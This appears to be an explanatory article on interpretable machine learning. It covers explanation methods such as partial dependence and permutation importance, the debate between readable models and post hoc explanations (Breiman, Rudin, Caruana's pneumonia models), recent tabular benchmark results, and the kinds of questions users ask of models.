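# Interpretable machine learning: what it is for, how it explains predictive models, and what it can say about which features matter

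## What interpretable machine learning is and how it is added to a predictive model

Interpretable machine learning is a set of methods for finding out how a predictive model reaches its predictions and which inputs matter most to them. A predictive model is a function that a computer learns from data. It uses known facts about a case to estimate an unknown one, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The models that predict best are often the hardest to understand, so most of the field's methods apply a separate procedure to the finished model. This procedure summarises the model's behaviour for people who want to debug it, justify it or learn from it.

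### A model of bicycle rentals

*Data and Models*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, shows how to predict the number of bicycles a company will rent out the next day. It uses 728 days of records from Capital Bikeshare in Washington, D.C. Each day's record gives the number of bicycles rented, which is the outcome to predict, and eight features, or input variables: the season, whether the day was a holiday, whether it was a workday, the general weather (good, misty or bad), the temperature, the humidity, the wind speed and the number of rentals two days earlier. Molnar treats the weather readings as if they were forecasts, so that the model could in principle run the evening before.

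Training a model means searching for a function whose predictions come close to the recorded outcomes. "Close" needs a number, and that number is the loss. With squared error, a common choice, a prediction of 4,000 bicycles on a day when 4,500 went out has a loss of 500², or 250,000. The training algorithm looks for a function with a low average loss on the training data. A flexible function can achieve that by fitting the accidents of those particular days, so the analyst holds back some of the records as test data and computes the average loss on them after training:

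$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, \hat f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the features of the $i$-th test day, $y_i$ for the true number of rentals, $\hat f$ for the model and $L$ for the loss.

Molnar trained four models on two thirds of the days and tested them on the rest. The two most accurate were a support vector machine and a random forest, which nobody can read directly. The square root of the average squared error was 852 bicycles for the support vector machine and 881 for the random forest, compared with 948 for a linear regression and 1,056 for a single decision tree.

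A decision tree is a model that people can read directly. *Decision trees*, a chapter in an online textbook, gives an example that predicts daily bicycle rentals from the temperature and the number of days since record-keeping began in 2011. The tree predicts around 1,800 bicycles up to about day 105, and around 3,900 from day 106 to day 430. After that, it predicts 4,600 if the temperature is below 12 degrees and 6,600 if it is above. These rules make up the whole model, so anyone can check a prediction by hand.

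A random forest consists of many such trees, often a hundred or more. The algorithm grows each one on a different random resample of the data and averages their predictions. A patient reader can still follow each tree, but not the average, because no part of the forest corresponds to "the effect of temperature". A linear regression does have such a part, since it multiplies each numerical feature by one coefficient. An analyst can have every number in the forest and still be unable to say how a warm day affects its prediction, so the forest is opaque even when nothing about it is secret. Neural networks are even more opaque, because a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook.

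A model can score well on test data even if it relies on irrelevant features. For example, *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, 2022) cites an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. If the test pictures have the same snow, the classifier's score will still look fine.

### The explanation layer

Molnar's textbook describes a stack with the world at the bottom, followed by the data people collect from it, the model learned from that data, and methods that present the model's behaviour in a form people can understand. These explanation methods only need to feed inputs to the model and collect its predictions, and they leave the model unchanged.

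Most such methods follow the same four steps, which Molnar's thesis calls sampling, intervention, prediction and aggregation. To see how the forest's predictions depend on temperature, the analyst takes a sample of recorded days and sets the temperature to 0 degrees on every one of them, leaving season, humidity and everything else unchanged. She runs the altered days through the forest and averages the predictions. Then she does the same at 1 degree, at 2 degrees and so on, and plots the averages, which reduces a function of eight variables to a single curve. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, the textbook's chapter on this kind of curve, reports that a random forest's predicted rentals rise with temperature up to about 20 degrees, flatten out and drop slightly around 30.

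The analyst can instead shuffle the temperature column, so that each day gets another day's temperature, and record how much the loss increases. This gives a single score for temperature, and repeating it for every feature gives a list of eight scores. Other methods search for a rule that constrains a single prediction. An invented example of such a rule is "on a holiday with bad weather the forecast stays below 3,000, whatever the other features are".

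All of these are much smaller than the model, which makes them useful but also means they lose information, since many quite different models could produce the same temperature curve. The altered days may also be unrealistic. For example, the average includes a January day at 30 degrees, although the forest's training data had no such day.

### Explanations as statistics of functions

Someone with a million incomes to describe will report a mean or a median. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that explanation methods do the same kind of work, with a function in place of the incomes. They define a statistic of a function as a mapping

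$$(f,\ P,\ x)\ \longmapsto\ (s_1,\dots,s_k)$$

An interpretation method takes three inputs: the model $f$, which can be any function that turns a list of feature values into one number; a probability distribution $P$ over the model's inputs, which describes which cases are common and which are rare; and a particular data point $x$. It returns a vector of $k$ numbers, $s_1$ to $s_k$, where $k$ is usually small. The temperature curve fits this definition: the function is the forest, the recorded days stand in for the distribution, and $k$ is the number of temperatures at which the analyst computed an average. The curve doesn't use $x$ because it isn't about any one day, but an explanation of next Saturday's forecast would need it.

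The definition is very broad. The expected loss on new data also counts as a statistic of a function, as do measures of whether a model treats groups of people fairly, so knowing that a procedure qualifies is not very informative. Bordt and colleagues emphasise a further condition, that a statistic has an interpretation only if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations meet this condition. They give a small change to a case that would have changed its prediction, which matches the ordinary question "what would have to be different?", and the result clearly holds only for that case.

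People can compute a statistic without knowing what it means. A well-known example is the p-value, which any statistical software can compute. It is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis (typically, that there is no effect) is true. Scientists still misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

Bordt and colleagues see the most trouble with feature scores. Many methods are meant to measure which features are important to a prediction, but they often give conflicting results for the same model. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with the theory of computation, where several separate definitions of "computable" turned out to be equivalent, which is a good reason to think they captured the idea. The definitions of importance are not equivalent, so they cannot all formalise the same concept.

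That seems right, but each score could still be meaningful. "Important" is a vague word, and different scores may correspond to different precise questions about importance. If so, we need to work out which question each score corresponds to, and more testing would not tell us. As Bordt and colleagues observe, it would be absurd to choose between the mean and the median by running both on a benchmark collection of datasets.

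### The basic distinctions

The linear regression of bicycle rentals is readable, or "interpretable by design", because the algorithm only considers functions of a form that people can follow. The temperature curve for the forest is a post hoc explanation, which the analyst computes after training. On these data, the linear model's error is about 100 bicycles larger than the support vector machine's, and whether that is acceptable depends on the model's purpose. Readability is also a matter of degree. With hundreds of features, a person can still read any one coefficient of a regression but can no longer keep the whole model in mind.

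Post hoc methods differ in how much access to the model's internals they need. Shuffling a column and measuring how the loss changes works on any model, so people call it model-agnostic. Gini importance is model-specific because it comes from the splits inside a forest's trees, and a support vector machine, for example, has no splits. Mechanistic interpretability relies even more on the model's internals. It studies the parts of a neural network, such as its activation patterns, to reverse-engineer how the network works.

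The curve and the eight scores are global explanations because they describe the forest over the whole dataset. A local explanation is about one prediction, for example why next Saturday's forecast is so low. If the analyst draws a separate temperature curve for each recorded day, she has hundreds of local explanations, and their average is the global curve.

Finally, a feature's effect differs from its importance. The effect is how the prediction changes as the feature changes. For example, the forecast rises with temperature up to 20 degrees and then stays flat. Importance is a score for how much the feature matters. It has no direction, so a high score for temperature doesn't show whether warm days raise or lower the forecast. The shuffling score also depends on how many bicycles people actually rented, while the curve uses only the model's predictions and can be drawn even if they are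 inaccurate.

*Methods Overview* warns that these distinctions are not always clear. Linear regression is a good example. Suppose the coefficient is 100 bicycles per degree, the average temperature is 15 degrees and the day's temperature is 25 degrees (made-up figures). Temperature then contributes 100 × (25 − 15), or 1,000 bicycles above the average, to that day's prediction. This number comes from simple arithmetic on a readable model, but it is also the feature's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that analysts normally compute as a post hoc, model-agnostic explanation.

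### Where the approach came from

Reading models directly is the older practice. Gauss and Legendre used linear regression in the early nineteenth century, and research on decision rules and trees goes back to the mid-twentieth, according to the short history in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020). Statisticians typically kept their models readable by restricting their form in advance.

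Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, attacked that habit in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), where he described two cultures. In the data modelling culture, which he put at 98 percent of statisticians, people assume a form for the process that produced the data, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. In the algorithmic culture, they treat the process as unknown and judge a function by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman objected that the majority's conclusions were about the model's mechanism rather than nature's, and could be wrong wherever the model fitted badly. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He advised statisticians to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

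Breiman gave an example using records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables. Logistic regression, the standard readable model in medicine, misclassified 17.4 percent of the patients, not much better than the 20.6 percent error from predicting that everyone survives. A random forest misclassified 12.3 percent. To see which variables the forest depended on, Breiman took each variable in turn, shuffled its values across patients, and measured the rise in errors. Shuffling variables 12 and 17 raised the errors most. The two were highly correlated, and a forest with either one alone did as well as a forest with both.

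Breiman then applied the same shuffling to the logistic regression, and neither variable was among its top three. The patients and the procedure were the same, so the difference came from the model. He chose to believe the more accurate model, which is reasonable as a rule, although the gap between the two error rates amounts to about eight patients.

Breiman used one procedure on two unlike models, and so already treated explanation as separate from the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made the general argument for this separation fifteen years later, in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, when deep neural networks had become popular and interest in interpretability was rising fast. They pointed out that a model can be as complex as its task requires if it does not also have to serve as its own explanation. The explanation can then suit its audience. They mention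 one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050. The explanation can also use words even where the model works on numerical encodings of text, and it can keep its form when a better model replaces the old one.

They also promoted their own method, LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, but they acknowledged drawbacks. A flexible model may use the same feature differently in different cases, so local explanations can be inconsistent with one another. A black box may also be unacceptable where the law requires an exact explanation.

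Researchers have never agreed on the field's vocabulary. Molnar and colleagues treat "explainable AI" as another name for the same field. In his thesis, Molnar uses "interpretability" for extracting knowledge about a model and "explanation" for single predictions. He also considers a proposal to define interpretability as how consistently a person can predict the model's result, but finds it too narrow because a list of importance scores is informative even though it would not let anyone predict a rental count. Rudin and colleagues (2021), who prefer readable models, object in another survey called *Interpretable Machine Learning* that review papers fail to separate explaining a black box from designing a model that people can read. They add that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, which makes the literature very difficult to follow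 even for them. A reader therefore has to check whether each paper explains a finished model or builds a readable one.

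## Deciding what the explanation is for, and whether a simpler model would do

Before picking an explanation method for a trained model, an analyst has to decide what the explanation is for. She also has to decide whether she needs a separate explanation at all, because a model that people can read directly might predict well enough for that purpose.

### Goals and audiences

*Goals of Interpretability*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, lists three goals: improving the model, justifying the model and its predictions to other people, and learning about the data. Molnar says that researchers who propose new methods rarely discuss which goals the methods serve, and admits that he added this chapter only in the third edition.

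Improving a model often means finding out that it relies on a shortcut. *Interpretation Goals*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on a project to recognise 54 classes of insects in photographs. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly good, but a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influence a prediction, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

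What counts as a justification depends on who is asking. Molnar borrows a list of six kinds of stakeholder. Creators build the system, operators interact with it directly, and executors make decisions based on its outputs. Decision subjects are the people those decisions affect, auditors investigate the system, and data subjects are the people whose records the model learned from. A rejected loan applicant is a decision subject and needs reasons she can contest, and in some places the law entitles her to them. A regulator approving a medical device is an auditor and wants to know that the model as a whole works as intended.

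Molnar's example is a competition to predict water supply, which he entered as a creator. He computed feature importance, found that snow in the surrounding mountains was the most important feature, and tried other sources of snow data, which helped improve the model. Entrants also had to produce reports explaining the forecasts to hydrologists and officials. An official who sees an unusually low forecast may have to issue a drought plan and change water allocations. She needs the reasons for that one forecast so she can compare them with what she knows and question the forecast if they conflict. Molnar's importance scores would not help her much, because snow can be the most important feature overall and still have little to do with why this year's forecast is low.

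When a model is used for discovery, the prediction itself may be of little interest. Molnar cites researchers who used random forests to predict almond yields in orchards. They wanted to know how fertiliser use and other features were related to yield, which a forecast alone doesn't show.

### When the loss leaves something out

None of these people would need an explanation if the loss measured everything they cared about. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) start from this point in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Machines sort letters by postal code and steer aircraft away from collisions without anyone asking for reasons. They argue that this is acceptable if mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied and validated the system well enough to trust it despite its imperfections.

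Otherwise, the need for an explanation comes from what they call incompleteness, which means that the formal problem omits something people want but cannot fully write down. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and reason about, as they can with an estimate of a missile's position. An omitted goal introduces a bias that nobody has quantified.

"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" gives five kinds of case in which a problem is incompletely specified. A scientist wants knowledge but cannot fully state what knowledge is. Nobody can list every situation in which a semi-autonomous car might fail, so testing cannot fully establish that it is safe. A lender may want to be fair, but its notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the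 treatment. Finally, two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict in ways that people can only resolve case by case.

In practice, this means naming what the test score fails to measure before asking for an explanation. The argument doesn't show that an explanation will reveal the missing part, and Doshi-Velez and Kim describe explanations as only one way of making such gaps visible. They also hypothesize that looking for bias or scientific patterns probably calls for a global explanation, and justifying one decision for a local one. A doctor at the bedside has to understand the explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days.

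Zachary Lipton made a similar diagnosis in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, arguing that people ask for interpretability when a model's training objective doesn't reflect the real consequences of using it. He reviewed the literature to see what researchers hoped to gain from interpretability, and found that they used the word for several different aims.

One aim is trust. Trust can mean confidence that the model performs well, and a good test score is enough for that without interpretability. It can also mean being comfortable with handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. If it only makes mistakes where people would make them too, handing over control makes things no worse. Another aim is causality. Researchers hope that associations in the model will suggest causes, although training doesn't guarantee that they will. A third is transferability, which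 means that the model keeps working when conditions change, including when people change their behaviour in response to it. A fourth is informativeness, which means that the model gives a human decision-maker useful information. This doesn't require seeing inside the model. For example, a diagnosis model could show a doctor similar past cases. The remaining aim is fair and ethical decisions. An accuracy figure gives little assurance that a model doesn't discriminate by race.

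A model may meet some of these aims but not others. The credit scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers know roughly what raises a score, and they can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. Lipton warns that such gaming may invalidate the score's predictive power. A transparent model can therefore still transfer badly, and its transparency may even contribute to the problem.

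"We need an interpretable model" is therefore too vague to act on. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) recommends translating each stakeholder's request into a formal specification, and predicts that this will produce several distinct problems. For example, "what would I have to change to get the loan?" can become a search for the smallest intervention on the inputs that leads to the desired output in a given causal model.

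### Three criteria for an interpretation

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, whose paper is also called *Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose judging any interpretation on predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy.

Predictive accuracy is how well the model approximates the relationships in the data. Even a perfect description of a bad model doesn't inform us about those relationships. Average accuracy isn't enough, because a model may do much worse on one class of cases, or change a great deal when the analyst trains it on slightly less data. Descriptive accuracy, which other authors call fidelity, is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. An interpretation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they are interested in. In genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation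 of the same model.

One of their examples concerns 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Researchers wanted to predict who would have a stroke within a year of the diagnosis, and their algorithm produced a list of seven rules. A doctor reads down the list and stops at the first rule that fits. The first rule gives patients over 60 with hemiplegia, or paralysis of one side of the body, an estimated risk of 58.9 percent. The second gives patients with a cerebrovascular disorder a risk of 47.8 percent, and the third gives those with a transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode, a risk of 23.8 percent. Two more rules cover narrowed neck arteries and altered consciousness. For everyone else, the estimated risk is 4.6 percent up to the age of 70 and 8.7 percent after that.

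The list's predictive accuracy was competitive with other methods. Its descriptive accuracy is perfect, since the list is the model. Its relevance depends on the reader. A doctor and a patient can get their answer in seconds, but an epidemiologist who wants to know how stroke risk rises with age would learn little. The 4.6 percent risk applies only to people under 70 who matched none of the earlier rules.

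Restricting a model to readable forms, as these researchers did, ensures descriptive accuracy but may reduce predictive accuracy. Adding an explanation layer leaves the predictions unchanged but may describe the model wrongly. Murdoch and colleagues recommend readable models when the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and an explanation layer when it is so complex that only an opaque model predicts reasonably well.

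### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that nobody should accept a possibly wrong description of a model in decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment. Her central argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched it in every case would be the same function and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

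An explanation can also match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model that uses race could therefore approximate its scores fairly well even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

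This argument works well against surrogate models, simple models that imitate a complex one. It is weaker against results such as the temperature curve for the bicycle forest. The curve shows an average of the forest's predictions rather than imitating the forest, and it can show that average correctly even though it leaves out a great deal. Rudin herself suggests calling such results "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations. Her objection still matters for a defendant, who needs an accurate account of his own case and can't do much with an average.

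Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. She says that when data have meaningful named features and are carefully preprocessed, complex classifiers often do no better than simple ones. She worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City from records going back to the 1890s. The algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 percent. Larger gains came from interpreting the results, noticing errors in the data and processing them again.

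Her best-known example is a rule list from an algorithm called CORELS, which searches a family $\mathcal F$ of rule lists for the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)\neq y_i\big]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

The sum is the fraction of training cases that the list $f$ gets wrong, the size is its number of rules, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. With $\lambda=0.01$, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS returned three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest.

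The list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives on these data. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and people have to enter them. If each entry had an independent 1 percent chance of a typing error, about 73 percent of forms would contain at least one error.

However, matching COMPAS doesn't show that three rules can match a complex learned model. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque because it is a trade secret. Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. She has better evidence from other studies of reoffending, in which standard machine learning methods and readable ones were about equally accurate.

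Rudin acknowledges that readable models can take more computation and more expert time. She thinks profit is a bigger obstacle, because it's hard to charge for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. She therefore considers banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would only require organisations to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

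### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example of what a readable model can reveal. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a system that learned readable rules from the same kind of data had found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they did better than average. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

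The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing, and they knew several ways to correct it. They still rejected the networks and chose logistic regression, because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, the networks might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk if those women had received aggressive treatment too.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a newer kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

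$$g(p)=b+\sum_{j}s_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k}s_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Each $s_j$ is a curve for one feature and can take whatever shape fits the data, and each $s_{jk}$ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model adds the values from these graphs to a constant $b$, and $g$ relates the total to the predicted probability $p$. In the pneumonia model, the total is a log-odds score. The average patient has a risk of about 10 percent, or a score of −2.2. A fever above 41.5 degrees adds about one point, which raises the risk to about 23 percent if everything else is average.

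The dataset had 14,199 patients and 46 features, and the model had 56 graphs, ten of them for pairs of features. The researchers also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using 3,956 features and training data from almost 200,000 patients. They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

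| Model | Readable form | AUC, pneumonia death | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | no | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | no | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model without pairs | yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA2M was the most accurate model for pneumonia and practically tied for the best on readmission. The comparison doesn't include a neural network. Networks from the 1990s scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them roughly level with the GA2M. On another pneumonia dataset the gap was much larger, 0.86 to 0.77.

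The asthma pattern had its own graph in the GA2M, which a doctor could delete or redraw. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons, and nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. The strange shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had counted those as normal and recorded them as zero.

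A test score could not have exposed the asthma problem. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so those with asthma really did die less often, and a model that predicted this was correct. Caruana (2022) said in a later lecture that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The insurer wants to know who will die given the care people usually get, while the hospital wants to know who would die without that care.

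An explanation method applied to the neural network would probably have shown the asthma effect too. An analyst could have set asthma to "yes" for every patient, then to "no", and compared the average predictions. The additive model's clearer advantage is that a doctor can correct one graph without changing the others. It also shows her all 56 graphs, including the ones she wouldn't have thought to check.

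### What the defenders of black boxes reply

Lipton doubts that a model is readable just because it belongs to a simple class. A linear model with thousands of coefficients, or with heavily engineered features, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. The readmission model, for example, had 4,456 terms. Rather than examine them all, Caruana and colleagues picked three patients and showed the six terms that added most to each one's risk. Each term is shown exactly as the model uses it, so Rudin's criticism that explanations can be unfaithful to the model doesn't apply, but the reader still sees only a selection.

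Even a small additive model can be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, writes that the graphs in current additive models are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or compare them with what they know. Koike's alternative restricts every pairwise graph to a single smooth bump. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairwise terms, and nearly as accurate as those with pairwise terms.

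Accuracy can also matter more than transparency. Lipton warns that using transparent models to build trust with doctors might conflict with the longer-term goal of better health care, and urges caution about giving up predictive power. This is a fair point where errors can be fatal, but it applies only if the opaque model really is more accurate on the cases it will be used for. Better test scores don't guarantee this, since the neural networks that rated asthma patients as low-risk had them.

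Some problems also lack meaningful named features. Murdoch and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained neural networks to predict how cells in a monkey's visual system respond to images. The networks fitted the responses accurately but gave little insight into them, so the researchers generated images that would make each simulated cell respond most strongly. They did this with eighteen models and looked for a result that held across them. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, but she thinks some forms of interpretability can be built into such networks without losing accuracy.

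Some people can't choose the model they need explained. ProPublica could not have replaced COMPAS with a rule list, and a patient's lawyer or a hospital that has bought a finished product can't replace the model either. At most, they can collect its predictions and analyse them from outside. Rudin's proposed ban is aimed at the organisations that deploy models, and until someone enacts it, outsiders will need explanation methods. A separate explanation layer also lets an organisation replace its model later without changing the form of its explanations, as Ribeiro and colleagues argued.

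### How large the accuracy gap is now

How much accuracy is lost by using a readable model depends on the data. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey, notes that complex models can be expected to be more accurate when the true function is complex, there is enough data, and the data cover the range of each variable well. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two tests of the trade-off between accuracy and readability. In 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks, combinations of many models outperformed readable ones by a limited margin, and a study of public policy problems found no direct trade-off.

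The evidence for tabular data, meaning data in rows and named columns, is now much broader. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept the 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met their other standards. Their public leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000. A lead of $d$ points means an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so a model 400 points ahead of another should beat it on about 91 percent of datasets.

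The leaderboard includes the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, a successor of Caruana's additive models that learns its curves with small decision trees. It also includes XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, usually synthetic ones. The user supplies the labelled rows of a new table, and the network predicts the missing outcomes without further training.

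When Erickson and colleagues launched the benchmark, foundation models excelled only on smaller datasets. By November 2025, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) could report that a foundation model substantially outperformed tuned tree-based models on TabArena. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give results for 99 methods, including these:

| Model | Readable form | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
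| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | no | 1,957 | 4.39% |
| XGBoost, tuned | no | 1,336 | 18.12% |
| EBM, tuned | yes | 1,220 | 21.24% |
| Random forest, tuned | no | 1,138 | 23.35% |
| Linear model, tuned | yes | 949 | 34.58% |

*TabPFN-3* (2026) defines improvability as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given model's, averaged over datasets. Elo counts only wins, so a model can have a much lower Elo than another even when its errors are only slightly higher.

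The EBM does better than the tuned random forest, Breiman's example of an accurate model that nobody can interpret. It isn't far behind XGBoost, which should beat it on about 66 percent of datasets. Most of that gap comes from regression (predicting a quantity), where XGBoost leads by 317 points, compared with 72 in classification. The regression figure comes from only 13 datasets and is quite uncertain. Against Kumo-Tabular, the EBM should lose about 99 percent of the time. Rudin's claim that there is often no significant difference was about older models. It still roughly holds between EBMs and boosted trees in classification, but the best opaque models are now well ahead.

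Such a lead can be smaller in practice than it sounds. If error is one minus the AUC, a 20 percent lower error could mean an AUC of 0.92 instead of 0.90. The benchmark also uses fixed datasets, so it can't measure improvements like the one Rudin made in New York by understanding her data better. The ranking of models can also change from one dataset to another. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares models on eight medical datasets. The foundation model TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on the diabetes data (0.842 to 0.828), but lower on the intensive care records in MIMIC (0.792 to 0.819) and eICU (0.759 to 0.792).

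On small tables, the readable models look better. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a foundation model to find which features interact, then built an EBM with those interactions. They chose datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features. On the regression problems in one collection, the opaque foundation model had an average rank of 1.63 among six models, where 1 is best, compared with 2.26 for the readable EBM and 3.30 for XGBoost, which uses boosted trees.

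It is less clear which readable model to try first. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. In regression, the best methods were EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. In classification, the methods had no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics didn't help much in predicting which method would do best. The methods that explicitly search for small models took much longer to train.

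### Choosing between a readable model and a layer

Averages over benchmarks can't settle the matter for a particular dataset, but it usually costs little to train both kinds of model and compare them. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a useful measure for this, called completeness:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{Err}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{Err}_{\text{best}}}$$

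Completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive baseline that a simple model delivers. When the best achievable error is unknown, the error of a flexible opaque model can stand in for it. Liang reports that several simple economic models of risky choice are nearly complete by this measure. For the hospital readmission data, logistic regression is 89 percent complete and the GA2M 99.9 percent, with one minus the AUC as the error, a coin flip as the baseline and boosted trees as the best model. Both figures depend on the opaque model used for comparison. A stronger one might lower them, so an analyst today should include a foundation model in the comparison.

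If the readable model is nearly complete, there is little reason to use anything else for a high-stakes decision about an individual, especially if people need to check each prediction by hand, combine it with information that isn't in the database, or correct the model when it has learned something like the asthma pattern. The case for the readable model is also strong when the model's own predictions will change the process that produces the data, because the test score is then a poor guide to how well the model will work. But the model has to be readable in practice, so someone from the intended audience should look at the actual rules or curves before the analyst relies on them.

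An explanation layer makes more sense when a readable model is much less accurate than a complex one and errors are costly, or when the inputs are images or other raw data. A layer is often enough for debugging, where a misleading explanation wastes some time but the developer can check it against the model. It may also suit scientific discovery, if the readable models fit so badly that their curves would describe the wrong relationship. Anyone examining someone else's model has to use a layer. A model that reads postal codes needs neither a layer nor a readable design.

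## Turning "which features matter?" into a precise question

Doctors, lenders and officials usually ask why a risk is so high or what they could do about it. They rarely ask for a feature importance score, so the analyst has to work out which calculation, if any, would answer their question.

### What users ask

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a bank of such questions. They worked out which questions each kind of existing explanation method could answer and wrote example questions on cards. Then they interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM whose products included tools for doctors and supply chain managers. Before going through the cards, most interviewees listed the questions their own users asked.

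The bank has nine main categories. Input, output and performance questions cover facts about the system, such as where its training data came from. "How" questions are about the model's overall logic, and "why" and "why not" questions are about one prediction. "What if" questions are about how the prediction would change if the case changed in a particular way. "How to be that" covers what would have to change to get a different prediction, and "how to still be this" covers what could change while the prediction stayed the same.

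The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them fitted these categories. Another 22 were too specific to one product to generalise. The remaining 24 led to an extra category for topics such as how the system will change over time. "Why" questions came up for every product and often ranked highest, whereas only three questions were "what if" or "how to be" questions. Many people with "how" questions just wanted to know the top features, or whether the model used a certain feature.

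A list of features did not always satisfy them. One designer, who worked on a tool for managing sales inventory, had tried LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. LIME could give a garment's boot cut as the reason it wouldn't sell, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

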